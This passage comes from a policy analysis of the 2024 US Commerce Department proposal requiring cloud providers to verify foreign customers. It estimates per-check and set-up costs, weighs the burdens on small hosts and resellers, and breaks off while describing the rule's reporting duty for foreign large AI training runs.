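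The Internet Infrastructure Coalition answered with much larger numbers, citing nearly 200 million live websites, each of which might need a host or a content delivery network, and billions of VPN users. These figures show that 1,000 accounts is too low for a big provider, but they do not give a better estimate. They are worldwide totals at one moment, while the department estimated new accounts per year at American firms. Many websites belong to Americans or use foreign hosts, and one customer can run hundreds of sites from one account. If one percent of those sites had foreign owners who each opened an account with an American provider in a given year, that would be about 2 million accounts, slightly more than in the high case.

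The coalition's members know how many customers they sign up each year and how many give a foreign address. Both sides were guessing, since the coalition left these figures out of its challenge to the department's number, perhaps because companies regard them as trade secrets.

Free plans could sharply increase the number of accounts the rule would reach. CCIA wrote that several providers give away encryption certificates and protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to knock it offline. Small businesses and civil society groups use these services. A provider would have to pay to identify each foreign user while earning nothing from them, and CCIA expected many of the free offers to end. The rule would then reach fewer accounts, and part of the burden would shift from providers to the people who lost these services.

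### Telling foreign customers from American ones

The department's account totals refer to customers subject to the rule, who are mainly foreigners. But a provider needs some information from every applicant to tell who is foreign, and CCIA concluded that providers would have to verify every actual or potential customer. BSA agreed, and expected that providers' staff would have to evaluate documents in many languages and search for the owners of corporate customers of every size.

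Providers would find it awkward to get proof of a customer's American status. CDT (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, used the documents that American employers must inspect as a guide and found that only a US passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate would be enough. A driver's license would not, because foreign visitors can get one. CDT expected many providers to keep copies of these documents in case of an audit, which would create new stores of Americans' identity documents.

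CDT described US persons as citizens and green card holders, but the proposed definition also includes anyone located in the United States, so a provider does not need to know the nationality of a customer in Texas. This makes most domestic sign-ups easier than CDT feared, because an American billing address, telephone number and internet connection together are decent evidence of location, though not conclusive. A VPN, for example, can make a user in Minsk appear to be in Dallas. American citizens living abroad are harder to verify, because their location suggests they are foreign and a passport may be the only good proof that they are not.

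The proposed rule also allowed checks without documents, so a provider could have run a light automated screen on all applicants and asked for documents only from those who seemed to be abroad or whose details did not match. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the department never stated what evidence would be enough, even for a cheap service with little potential for abuse. With possible fines of $250,000 per violation, a cautious lawyer would advise checking everyone.

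Suppose a provider gains 100,000 customers a year, of whom 20,000 are foreign. Full checks on the foreign customers alone would cost about $779,000 at the department's rate. If an employee also spent one minute screening each of the 100,000 applicants, the total would be about $975,000. Full checks on all of them would cost $3.9 million. The provider has to check everyone in some way, but the check need not be a full one. If the department had listed acceptable evidence, this provider might have saved almost $3 million a year.

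CCIA argued that the emergency powers statute covers only transactions with some foreign interest, so the department could not make companies collect and keep data on purely American transactions. The department could reply that sorting customers is necessary to regulate the foreign ones. The Motion Picture Association would have liked checks on all customers because, TorrentFreak reported, it believed that American business customers commit a "non-negligible" share of the abuse.

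### How the total changes with the counts

The table applies the department's high-case time and wage assumptions to different numbers of firms and accounts. The first three rows use the department's figure of 1,000 new accounts per firm. The last row assumes four large providers with a million each.

| Firms covered | Number of firms | New accounts a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's high case | 1,837 | 1.8 million | $172 million |
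| Hosting and data processing firms | 11,482 | 11.5 million | $1.1 billion |
| Coalition's count of entities | 17,000 | 17 million | $1.6 billion |
| Four very large providers | 4 | 4 million | $156 million |

Four companies with many customers would each spend about $39 million on checks, together nearly as much as the 1,837 firms in the department's estimate. An error in the number of accounts at a handful of companies could therefore change the estimated total cost more than the outcome of the dispute about telecommunications resellers would.

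The $1.6 billion cost would be about half of one percent of the wider data processing and hosting industry's 2022 revenue, which Federal Reserve Economic Data's *Total Revenue for Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* (2024) puts at $308 billion. Nearly half of the $1.6 billion is the cost of writing, updating and certifying programs, calculated by multiplying one firm's paperwork cost by 17,000.

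These totals are illustrations, not forecasts. The $1.6 billion figure counts each business location as a firm and assumes that a document-scanning company would have the same compliance program and the same thousand new foreign accounts as a cloud provider. The $39 million figure is based on a round number of one million accounts, not any company's reported sign-ups. Checking that many accounts at 20 minutes each would take 330,000 hours a year, the work of about 165 full-time managers, and a provider of that size would surely automate most of it. Actual costs could exceed these totals because the department's model leaves out the cost of the software and engineering that automation requires.

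## The cost of checking one customer

The Department of Commerce priced an identity check at $39, the cost of 20 minutes of an operations manager's time. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition countered with $500 to $4,500, taken from a survey of banks. Companies that sell automated identity checks advertise them for a dollar or two. The figures differ so much mainly because they describe different customers. Pricing individuals and companies separately removes most of the disagreement.

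### Checking an individual

A check begins when the customer fills in a form with the details that the 2024 proposal required. This takes no staff time once the form exists.

The provider then has to verify that the person is real and is the one signing up. In the usual automated check, the customer photographs a passport or identity card and takes a selfie. Software reads the document, looks for signs of forgery, compares the two faces and tests whether the selfie shows a live person. Veriff, a company that sells such checks, says in its price list, *Plans & Pricing*, that the average decision takes six seconds.

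Looking a customer up in a database is cheaper than checking a document and selfie, where a suitable database exists. The payments company Stripe charges $1.50 to check a document and selfie but only $0.50 to match a name and date of birth against a national identity number, according to Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*. It offers the lookup only for American social security numbers, so a provider could use it to test a claim to be American, but not to identify most of the foreign customers the rule was about.

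The next step is to screen the customer against the government's sanctions lists. Software can do this in an instant, but common names produce false matches, and the proposal's minimum data would have made these hard to clear. The required details include neither a date of birth nor a national identification number, the easiest ways to tell an innocent customer from a listed person with the same name. A provider that had seen a passport would know the date of birth, but one that relied on lighter methods might have to ask the customer for it.

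Software cannot approve every customer, because some passports have expired, some photographs are blurred, and some customers pay with a relative's card. An employee has to review these cases, ask for better evidence and decide whether to open the account.

Finally, the provider files the results and checks again from time to time. The proposal let providers set the interval based on their assessment of risk. A provider that repeated the full check every three years would pay for three checks on a customer who stayed eight years.

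### The price of an automated check

Veriff charges $0.80 for a fully automated document and selfie check, $0.64 for sanctions screening, $0.09 for alerts if the customer later appears on a list, and $0.30 for two more years of storage, for a total of $1.83. Sumsub's *Pricing & Plans* lists a similar bundle, with proof of address, for $1.85.

These bundles do not quite match the cloud proposal. Part of Veriff's screening fee pays for searches the proposal did not require, such as checks on whether the customer holds public office or has appeared in damaging news stories. Two years of storage would often be too short, because the proposal's two-year retention period began when the account closed. If an account stayed open for five years, the provider would have had to keep its records for about seven.

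Other sellers charge $0.25 to $4 per person, according to Trust Swiftly's *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison (2026 Update)* (2026). Trust Swiftly competes with the companies it lists, and the $0.25 is its own price, which comes with a minimum bill of $1,000 a month. About a third of the 29 sellers publish no price per check. Large customers pay less. For example, one seller's price falls from €1.40 to €0.50 as volume grows. Trust Swiftly suggests that companies with more than a million checks build their own software, at a high initial cost but for less than a cent per check afterwards.

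List prices leave out the provider's own staff, who handle the cases that software cannot decide. The full cost is roughly this:

*cost of a check = vendor's fee + share of applicants sent to manual review × cost of one review*

If each check costs Stripe's $1.50 and 5 percent of applicants also need a review at the department's $39, a check costs $1.50 + 0.05 × $39 = $3.45 on average, less than a tenth of the department's figure.

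The 5 percent failure rate is an assumption. Trust Swiftly reports that customers who pay only for successful checks save just a few percent, which suggests a similar failure rate. But a cloud provider that attracted many fraudsters would see more failures. Failures do not always lower the bill, because Stripe charges for a completed check even if the person fails.

The cost of a review is also uncertain. A difficult case could take an hour, but a compliance officer could handle it for less than an operations manager would. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which writes US anti-money-laundering rules, put a compliance officer's time at $48.95 an hour in *Renewal Without Change of the Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers* (2024). The table shows the cost of one check, including the $1.50 fee, under different assumptions.

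| Share sent to review | Compliance officer, 20 minutes ($16) | Operations manager, 20 minutes ($39) | Operations manager, one hour ($118) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $1.83 | $2.28 | $3.86 |
| 5 percent | $2.32 | $3.45 | $7.40 |
| 20 percent | $4.76 | $9.30 | $25.10 |

Even the most expensive combination costs less than having a manager spend 20 minutes on every customer. In the $3.45 example, reviews cost more than the software, so a provider would save more by halving the number of referrals than by halving the vendor's fee.

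A provider can also pay a vendor to do the reviews. Veriff charges $0.59 more per check for a plan in which its specialists review undecided cases. If those were 5 percent of the total, each review would cost at most about $12, since the extra fee also covers fraud detection tools. Another vendor, Didit, charges $0.33 for a basic check and $0.20 for an AI agent to write a report on a case awaiting review and recommend a decision. At those prices, checking an individual could cost well under a dollar, but a provider facing a possible $250,000 penalty might still want an employee to make the decision.

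### Two cheaper comparisons

Banks, brokers and similar firms have run customer identification programs since the early 2000s. In *Renewal Without Change of the Customer Identification Program Regulatory Requirements* (2024), FinCEN estimated that they spend two minutes per new account on identifying the customer, consulting government lists and keeping records. At the hourly rate it used, $106.30, that comes to $3.54 per account.

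The closeness to $3.45 is partly luck, because FinCEN's figure covers labor but not software fees. FinCEN also counted only the time that the rule adds, and it took the two minutes from an earlier notice without citing any measurement. Still, two American departments described much the same steps within five months of each other, and one allowed ten times as long as the other. For upkeep of the written program, FinCEN allowed ten hours a year and the Department of Commerce allowed between 36 and 312.

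Even $3.45 is a lot for a very cheap product such as a domain name, which often sells for around ten dollars a year. If a registrar earns $2 a year on a name, a full identity check at that price would consume about the first 21 months of profit. The European Union has dealt with this problem in its NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022. Article 28 requires registries and registrars to collect each registrant's name, email address and telephone number and to adopt procedures for verifying them. Under the directive's preamble, they should verify at least one means of contact, which a registrar can do by emailing a link. The email costs almost nothing to send, but a reply proves only that someone reads the mailbox.

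### What the survey of banks measured

The coalition's much higher range comes from Fenergo's *KYC in 2022*, a survey of 1,055 senior executives at 100 corporate and institutional banks. Fenergo sells KYC software, so it had a reason to show that doing the work by hand is expensive. The survey had about ten respondents per bank, so many of the answers must describe the same costs. The executives' estimates may also differ from the banks' accounts.

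The bigger problem is that the survey was about corporate clients. Fenergo's *The Cost of KYC Compliance in Finance* reports that two thirds of respondents put the cost of reviewing one such client between $1,501 and $3,500. Fenergo's later article, *KYC compliance for banks* (2024), reports that 54 percent spent between $1,500 and $3,000 and 21 percent spent more, which leaves about a quarter below $1,500. The coalition's $500 and $4,500 are therefore probably the ends of the range of answers, with most banks well inside it.

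At $48.95 an hour, $1,500 to $3,500 would buy 31 to 72 hours of a compliance officer's time. Banks may need that long. More than half of them took 61 to 150 days to complete a review, and staff spent much of that time gathering data and entering it into several systems, according to Fenergo's *Arduous client onboarding and KYC costing banks millions* (2022). Banks also have to judge how risky a client is and watch for unusual transactions. Under the cloud proposal, providers would have to establish who a customer was, but not study the customer's finances.

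The coalition also wrote that most banks conduct 2,000 to 4,000 "KYC events" a month. Fenergo describes these as changes at existing clients, such as a new chief executive, that a bank has to assess. Because they are not full reviews, multiplying their number by the cost of a full review would greatly exaggerate what banks spend.

Fenergo's later research found similar costs. The financial news site FF News reports the 2024 figures as $2,250 for a medium-risk client at a corporate bank and $2,089 at commercial banks. These amounts might apply to a multinational company that signs a $100 million computing contract, because such a customer can have as many layers of ownership as any bank client. The expense would be negligible for a provider with a contract that size. The figures are almost no help in estimating the cost of checking an individual who rents a server with a credit card.

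### Companies and their owners

To check a company, a provider has to confirm that it exists, usually in a commercial register, then identify the people who own or control it and check each of them. The small Lisbon software company from the earlier example has two large shareholders and a managing director, so the provider would need to run three personal checks, costing about $10 at $3.45 each. Sumsub and Veriff also sell company checks, but only in plans that they price by quotation.

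Staff time costs more than the three personal checks. FinCEN estimated that a bank needs 40 to 120 minutes to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners and record the results. It used the average, 80 minutes, which costs about $65 at a compliance officer's rate and $157 at the rate the Department of Commerce used for an operations manager. The range was itself an estimate from a group representing banks, which had argued that FinCEN's previous figure was too low.

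Banks also have an easier task than cloud providers would have had. A bank may accept a company's own statement of who its owners are, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. The bank then only has to verify that the people named are who they claim to be. The coalition objected that the cloud proposal gave providers no assurance that they could rely on what customers told them. A cautious provider might therefore have investigated whether the company had named the right people, which is much harder than checking a passport.

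A provider that doubted a customer's answer about its owners would often have no other source to check. The coalition wrote that ownership information is generally not public, that many companies consider it commercially sensitive, and that cloud providers rarely ask for it today. Even for publicly traded companies, public information covers only direct shareholders.

Indirect holdings make the work harder, because the 25 percent threshold counted shares a person controls as well as shares the person owns. Suppose a holding company in Luxembourg owns 60 percent of the Lisbon firm. One woman owns 40 percent of the holding company, and many small investors own the rest. Multiplying the two shares gives her 24 percent of the Lisbon firm, just below the threshold. But if her 40 percent is enough to control the holding company, she controls its entire 60 percent stake and counts as a beneficial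 owner. To find out, the provider might need the holding company's shareholder list and any voting agreements, even though the holding company is not its customer.

A customer's ownership can also change after the account opens. The coalition thought it would probably be impossible in practice to comply fully with the duty to keep ownership information up to date.

FinCEN has excused banks from identifying and verifying a company's owners again each time the company opens another account, and in November 2026 it proposed writing that relief into its regulations, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Similar relief could save cloud providers a good deal, because a company may open a separate account for each of its projects. At $65 per check, checking the owners once instead of for each of ten accounts would save $585.

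### What remains of the American ownership register

A government register of company owners could replace some of this work. The Corporate Transparency Act created one in the United States, and from January 2024 tens of millions of companies had to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. Government agencies could consult the register, and banks could do so with a customer's consent, but the law did not give cloud providers access.

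FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. According to Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, the change exempted 99.9 percent of companies. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks.

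The remaining duty applies only to certain foreign companies that have registered to do business in an American state, and only to their non-American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The register would therefore rarely help a cloud provider, even one with access to it. The Lisbon company would not appear in it, because it can rent a server online without registering in any state. Nor would a Delaware company with owners in Lisbon, because every company formed in the United States is exempt. Yet the cloud proposal would have required providers to identify the owners of such a company. A Portuguese company that had registered to do business in Texas might be in the register, but few cloud customers are likely to have done that.

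### What an average check would cost

The next table sets the estimates beside the rent on a server that costs $5 a month.

| Estimate | Customer | Staff time | Cost | Equivalent in server rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN, customer identification | New account at a financial firm | 2 minutes | $3.54 | 3 weeks |
| Automated check, 5 percent reviewed | Individual | 1 minute on average | $3.45 | 3 weeks |
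| Department of Commerce | Any new cloud account | 20 minutes | $39 | 8 months |
| FinCEN, beneficial owners | Company opening a bank account | 80 minutes | $65 | 13 months |
| Fenergo, two thirds of answers | Corporate client of a bank | Not given | $1,501–$3,500 | 25–58 years |

A provider's average cost per check depends on its mix of customers. If an individual costs $3.45 to check and a company $65, the average is about $9.60 when 10 percent of new customers are companies, and it reaches the department's $39 only when about 58 percent are. So the department's figure is probably too high for a web host that serves mostly individuals, at least before counting the cost of fitting the software into the sign-up process. It may be too low for a provider that sells mainly to companies.

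A few customers who are hard to check could change this result. If one customer in 70 needed a review costing $2,500 and the others cost $3.45 each, the average would again be about $39. The number of expensive reviews would depend largely on whether providers could accept a company's own statement about its owners, as banks do. If they could, few cloud customers would need anything like a corporate bank's review. Otherwise, checking a company with several layers of owners could realistically cost $500, the low end of the coalition's range, even if the company only wanted a $5 server.

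## The burden on smaller providers and resellers

A small web host could afford to verify foreign customers at a few dollars per check. Setting up the checks would cost more, because the host has to change its sign-up process, securely store copies of passports, and write a customer identification program that the government may ask to see. Much of this work is the same whether the host has 2,000 customers or 200,000.

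### Fixed costs and costs per customer

Fixed costs are those that do not depend on how many customers a provider checks. Under the 2024 proposal they would have included reading the rule, writing the customer identification program, building the systems to run it, and updating and certifying it every year. The vendor's fee and the staff time for doubtful cases are costs per customer. Together they give:

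*cost per customer = yearly fixed costs ÷ customers checked in the year + cost of one check*

In the official tables, a provider with no foreign resellers has fixed costs of between about $8,100 and $44,700 a year. At $3.45 per check, the earlier figure for automated checks when staff review 5 percent of cases, a host that checks 2,000 foreign customers a year would pay between $7.50 and $26 per customer, including fixed costs. A provider that checks a million would pay about $3.50.

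A giant provider would have higher fixed costs than a small host because it has more products, more ways to sign up and more countries to deal with. But those costs would have to be 500 times as high for the two companies to pay the same per customer.

The tables also leave out engineering, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered a large part of the work. Its members' sign-up systems collect what a company needs to take payments and send invoices, but they cannot accept an identity document or compare a live photograph with a passport. The coalition added that engineers rebuilding these systems could not work on new products.

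### One member's estimate of $1 million

According to the coalition, one of its members estimated that a smaller company would need "at least a year of dedicated engineering work" and more than $1 million just to set up a customer identification program.

This is weak evidence. The i2Coalition, which opposed the rule, did not name the member or explain how it arrived at the figure, and "smaller" could mean a company with ten employees or one with 400. The coalition says it has more than 100 member brands, most of them small or medium-sized businesses, so it could have asked a dozen of them for estimates and published the range.

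The $1 million figure is high but not absurd. The Commerce Department used a rate of $118 an hour for an operations manager, or about $245,000 a year for a full-time employee, so $1 million would pay four people for a year. If the job took only one engineer, about three quarters of the money would be left for lawyers, vendor contracts and secure storage, which seems generous. The member may have had a thorough program in mind, since the coalition described the engineering in terms of identity documents and live photographs. The proposal also allowed checks without documents, and a host that used those for most customers would have less to build.

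The department's method, which uses a 7 percent discount rate, spreads a $1 million cost over ten years at about $133,000 a year. The official tables list $1,256 a year for developing a program, roughly a hundredth as much. The official figure covers a manager's time to write the program, while the member's presumably includes the system behind it. Ten years is a long life for a sign-up system, and if the host had to rebuild it after five, the yearly cost would be about $228,000.

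If all 1,837 firms in the department's high case spent $1 million each on set-up, that alone would cost $244 million a year, more than the $172 million the department estimated for all the work. Most of those firms probably sell no cloud services, but even 200 small providers spending that much would add about $27 million a year.

### Set-up cost as a share of revenue

The next table compares two invented companies. The small host has $2 million in yearly revenue and checks 2,000 new foreign customers a year. The very large provider has $50 billion in revenue and checks 1 million. The large provider's set-up costs are assumed to be $100 million, 100 times the member's estimate, because its business is more complicated.

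| Yearly cost | Small host | Share of revenue | Very large provider | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, official figure | $1,256 | 0.06% | $1,256 | Almost nothing |
| Set-up, from the member's estimate | $133,000 | 6.7% | $13.3 million | 0.03% |
| Checks at $3.45 each | $6,900 | 0.3% | $3.45 million | 0.007% |

Even with a set-up bill 100 times as large as the small host's, the large provider pays a share of its revenue about 1/250 as large. The price of each check hardly affects the small host's costs, which would fall far more if set-up took six months instead of a year than if vendors halved their fees.

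If the small host keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the set-up cost would take two thirds of that profit every year for ten years. The host would need the full $1 million, equal to six months' revenue, at the start. It could raise its prices, but with 10,000 customers it would need about $13 more a year from each, while its larger competitors would need much less. It could instead stop serving foreigners and avoid most of the checks, but it would still have to establish that its remaining customers were American.

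By the member's estimate, set-up would cost less than 1 percent of revenue only for companies that take in more than about $13 million a year. By the official figure, it would cost less than 1 percent for any company with annual revenue above $126,000. Whether the rule would threaten small hosts therefore depends heavily on a cost that the industry estimated but the department did not.

Small companies might also have missed the one-year compliance deadline. A company that needed at least a year of engineering would have had to start on the day the final rule appeared, and might still have finished late.

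### Research on compliance costs and company size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) estimates how much of an employer's wage bill goes to employees who work on regulatory compliance, using data on the jobs at individual American workplaces and the tasks in each occupation. The average share was 1.34 percent. It rose with company size up to about 500 employees and then fell, so small firms did not bear the largest burden relative to their wage bills.

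In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of the wage bill devoted to compliance was roughly 47 percent higher at firms of about 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The share at these 500-employee firms was also 18 percent higher than at large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. These figures imply that the share is about a quarter higher at large firms than at the smallest ones.

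Fixed costs alone would produce the opposite pattern, with the smallest firms paying the largest share. According to The Regulatory Review, the researchers also consider tiered rules and uneven enforcement. Many American rules exempt small firms or require less of them, so a growing company takes on new duties as it crosses each threshold. Regulators may also watch small firms less closely.

The cloud proposal lacked tiers, which help keep compliance costs down for small firms. Every provider needed a program suited to its size, but the minimum data and yearly certification were the same for all. The smallest hosts might well have paid the most relative to their size, though the research cannot confirm this because it covers American regulation as a whole, not rules of this kind. The department planned to choose providers for compliance assessments according to risk, so weak enforcement might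 still have let some small hosts avoid the cost, but only by breaking the law.

The study also counts only the wages of a company's own staff. In a brief with the same title, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cite industry surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. The share may be higher for a host with ten employees, which would probably buy its identity checks from a vendor and its legal advice from a law firm. Almost none of that spending would appear in its wage bill, so the study could understate the burden on the smallest firms.

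### Resellers in the United States

A company can sell cloud services without owning servers by renting capacity and reselling it in smaller pieces. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated US resellers as providers. A web agency in Ohio that resells capacity from a data center operator in Virginia would therefore need its own know-your-customer program, file its own certifications and face the same maximum penalties as the operator.

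The line between resellers and other customers is not always clear. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that many kinds of online services run on rented computing power, including sites where people upload résumés or images. The bureau gave no test for deciding whether a service built on rented capacity is reselling it. The coalition wanted the term to cover only companies that resell with the provider's express permission. That definition would be easy to apply, but it would miss anyone who resold servers from an ordinary account without telling the provider.

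Other commenters wanted a narrower definition of a US provider, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some companies told the department that they already had safeguards against abuse and that further safeguards would bring undue cost and paperwork.

The proposal is unclear about which company has to check the agency's clients. It defines a customer as someone who contracts with the provider, so the operator would check the agency and the agency would check its clients. But in the preamble, the bureau wrote that providers need not verify an account opened by a US person unless, among other exceptions, part of it is "resold to a foreign person". If the agency rented one server to a client in Toronto, the operator might also have to identify that client, who would then go through two checks.

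### Why resellers guard their customer lists

The coalition objected that the operator often cannot identify a reseller's clients, because the reseller signs them up and collects their payments.

Resellers have a good reason to keep their client lists from suppliers, who often sell directly to the public too. A supplier with a list of the agency's clients could offer each of them the same server without the agency's markup. The coalition called customer information a "highly guarded, valuable asset" and warned that the rule could force companies to rewrite their contracts so that each had the data it needed, even where this created conflicts of interest.

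The objection is strongest if the operator has to verify the agency's clients itself. If each company checks only its direct customers, the agency doesn't have to share its client list. The bureau could have settled the matter in one sentence by stating that a US reseller's checks were enough for every company above it in the chain.

### What a supplier owes for its foreign resellers

The operator in Virginia would have to make sure that the Warsaw firm, which the bureau could not regulate directly, ran an equivalent program. It would have to notify the department before supplying a new foreign reseller, file a certification form for each foreign reseller every year, and report when a reseller changed the person in charge of its program. If the department asked for a reseller's program, the operator would have ten calendar days to provide it.

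Ten days is enough for a supplier that already has the document, and the proposal required suppliers to keep copies. It is harder to collect customer identification programs from every foreign reseller, keep them current and judge whether they are good enough. Some may be in other languages.

On the yearly form, a reseller would also have to disclose information it would rather keep from its supplier: the number of customers, a description of the markets served, the tools used to detect abuse and a list of any further resellers. The Warsaw firm would not have to name its customers except in reports on AI training. But the operator, which may be a competitor, would learn how large the firm was and where it was growing.

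The department estimated that each provider would spend $15,730 at the start to educate its foreign resellers and up to $11,000 a year to process their reports. It had no count of these resellers, whose names their suppliers keep confidential, so the estimate is the same whether a provider has one or several hundred. For a provider with 200, the initial $15,730 comes to $79 per reseller, or about 40 minutes of a manager's time. If each reseller needed a week of a manager's help instead, the provider would spend $944,000.

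The department said it might be able to better estimate the cost of the reseller rules once certifications started to arrive, which would be after it had imposed the rules.

The proposal is also vague about how far down the chain these duties go. The preamble defines a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider, but the definition in the regulation itself doesn't mention a US provider. If the Warsaw firm sells capacity to a smaller firm in Vilnius, which then resells it, the operator is responsible for one program under the preamble's definition and possibly two under the regulation's. The operator has no contract with the Vilnius firm and would have to go through the Warsaw firm to get anything from it.

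### Ending a reseller relationship

If a supplier received evidence that a foreign reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account and, where relevant, report the malicious activity to the authorities. The supplier would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would increase the risk of abuse.

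The preamble is stricter, requiring termination within 30 days of the evidence without mentioning a chance to fix the problem. Slack, Duffy and colleagues described the duty in this stricter form in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a notice from the law firm Fenwick. A cautious supplier would probably have followed their reading. Deliberately avoiding the facts would not have protected a supplier, because "knowledge" in the proposal includes awareness of a high probability, and such avoidance would count as awareness.

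Closing the account would also cut off the reseller's customers, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. If the Warsaw firm has 300 customers, all 300 might have a month or less to move their websites and data. The operator would lose the firm's business and might be sued for breach of contract. The bureau asked for comments on the contractual difficulties but did not estimate their cost.

Suppliers would have an incentive to drop small foreign resellers pre-emptively. A reseller that brings in $3,000 a year is not worth a week of a manager's time, which costs $4,720, let alone the risk of a penalty. Larger resellers would be worth keeping, so the rule might have pushed foreign customers from small resellers to large ones even if every reseller was honest.

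### Why the department refused to exclude small firms

Federal law required the department to consider ways of reducing the burden on small firms. The department considered exempting them but decided against it because it believed even this exemption could let attackers "perpetrate attacks on the entire network", which would put critical infrastructure and the wider economy at risk.

There are good reasons not to exempt small providers. A server that rents for $5 a month can be used to attack a hospital whether its provider has ten employees or 100,000. And if attackers had moved to exempt hosts, an honest small host could have ended up with many more criminal customers.

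But this is an argument against excluding small firms altogether, and the department could have made compliance cheaper for them in other ways, such as giving them a second year or publishing a model program that any small host could copy. Under Executive Order 13984, the department had to avoid an "undue burden" on providers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether small resellers might find it harder to develop a program. Its proposal contained some relief, but most of it would have done little to reduce engineering costs, which are the largest.

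### Using a supplier's program

The bureau's main concession to US resellers was to let them use or adopt their supplier's program by agreement. The agency in Ohio could have adopted the operator's written procedures instead of drafting its own, and saved most of the $9,440 that the department estimated for the task.

The concession applied only to a company that was "only a reseller", so an agency that also owned a few servers might not have qualified. It also required the supplier's consent, which the supplier might have refused or charged for. An agency that used its supplier's program would still have needed its own systems to collect its clients' details, verify the foreign clients and store the records, and it would still have had to certify every year. A procedure written for the supplier's sign-up software might not have worked with the agency's.

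The operator could have saved the agency much more by also letting it use the operator's verification system, which would have left the agency almost nothing to build. But the names and addresses of the agency's clients would then have passed through the operator's computers, which is what resellers most want to avoid. A contract could forbid the operator from using the data for sales, though the agency would have trouble proving a breach. An independent vendor would be safer for the agency but more expensive.

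### The exemption for abuse-deterrence programs

Small providers could also seek the abuse-deterrence exemption, and the department suggested that each provider could decide whether an exemption or an identification program was less burdensome. A consortium for sharing threat data was to offer tools and expertise to smaller members, but the proposal did not name one or explain who would pay for it.

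The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the exemption would probably cost more to obtain than an identification program. One of the warning signs a provider had to consider was suspicious identity evidence, which it would see only if it asked customers for identification. The coalition also wanted a provider's exemption to cover all its resellers. Under the proposal, the agency in Ohio would have needed its own exemption.

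CCIA supported abuse-deterrence programs in principle and wanted them to be the main approach. But it expected many companies to choose identification programs because the proposal offered no grace period after a refusal, no notice before the department withdrew an exemption and no appeal afterwards. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology also saw promise in the exemption. It wanted the department to specify the minimum contents of an acceptable program, allow time for good-faith efforts to establish one, and provide due process before revoking an exemption.

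A small host could have treated the application as a bet. If an abuse-deterrence program costs *A* and an identification program costs *C*, applying saves money on average only when:

*chance of success > A ÷ C*

With *C* at $1 million and *A* at an assumed $300,000, the host would need a better than 30 percent chance of getting the exemption to justify applying. It would need better odds if the Secretary of Commerce might later revoke the exemption, because it would then have to build the identification program anyway. If the coalition is right that *A* is larger than *C*, applying would cost more than it could save. Applying makes the most sense for a large provider that already has most of what the exemption requires, so the exemption would mostly have helped the companies that needed it least.

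### Shared vendors and the coalition's safe harbors

Identity-checking vendors offer small hosts more practical help than either concession. A vendor builds its document reader and face comparison once and spreads the cost over all its clients, so a small host can buy the same technology as a large one at a similar price per check. Minimum charges reduce this advantage a little. Trust Swiftly's minimum is $1,000 a month, so a host with 2,000 checks a year would pay $6 for each. The total of $12,000 a year is still much less than the cost of developing such a system alone.

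The host's own engineers would still have to connect the service to its sign-up process and decide what happens when a customer fails the check. The companies that sell billing and sign-up software to small hosts could do part of this work once for all the hosts they supply. If they did, the cost for a typical host might fall well below $1 million. A host that wrote its own sign-up software would benefit less.

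The coalition asked for safe harbors, meaning specific practices that the department would accept as compliance. They would apply to providers whose terms let them suspend customers suspected of illegal activity. A provider could treat a customer as American based on an American IP address, a billing address or the customer's own statement. It could accept what foreign individuals said about themselves unless it had a specific reason for doubt. For information about a foreign company's owners, a provider would only have to make two good-faith requests at sign-up and further requests each year, even if nobody replied. The coalition cited a communications rule that similarly lets video distributors rely on certificates from program makers.

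These measures would remove most of the uncertainty that leads small firms to check customers more than they need to, but they would also remove most of the checking. A provider could comply and still accept a hacker who used a VPN to pass as American or gave a false name.

The coalition's first request was broader still. It asked the department to exempt all mass-market services, which it defined as those designed for, marketed to and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. This would have spared nearly every small host the set-up costs, but it would also have exempted the cheap, quickly rented servers that were a main reason for Order 13984.

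## Reporting large AI training runs

The 2024 proposal would also have required American providers to tell the Department of Commerce when they knew a foreign customer might train a large AI model on their machines. This duty concerned far fewer customers than the identity checks did, and filing a report would have cost almost nothing compared with the price of the computing. The dispute is mostly about how providers would find out what their customers were training.

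### What triggered a report

Under section 7.308 of the proposed text, a provider had to report a foreign customer's transaction if it led, or might lead, to someone training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Deals that another party made for a foreigner counted too. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples. In the first, a foreign company signs a contract to train such a model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American cloud company invests in a foreign AI developer, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In the third, a project starts out too small to report but becomes reportable when changes in the training show that the model will be larger or more capable than planned. In the fourth, an American company has to report a model it trains for a foreign client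 on machines it keeps in someone else's building.

The first part of the report identifies the customer, with nearly the same details as an identity check. The second part describes the training run:

- the estimated number of arithmetic operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of AI chip used
- the policies that protect the trained model from theft
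- any security breach in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to a model or its source code

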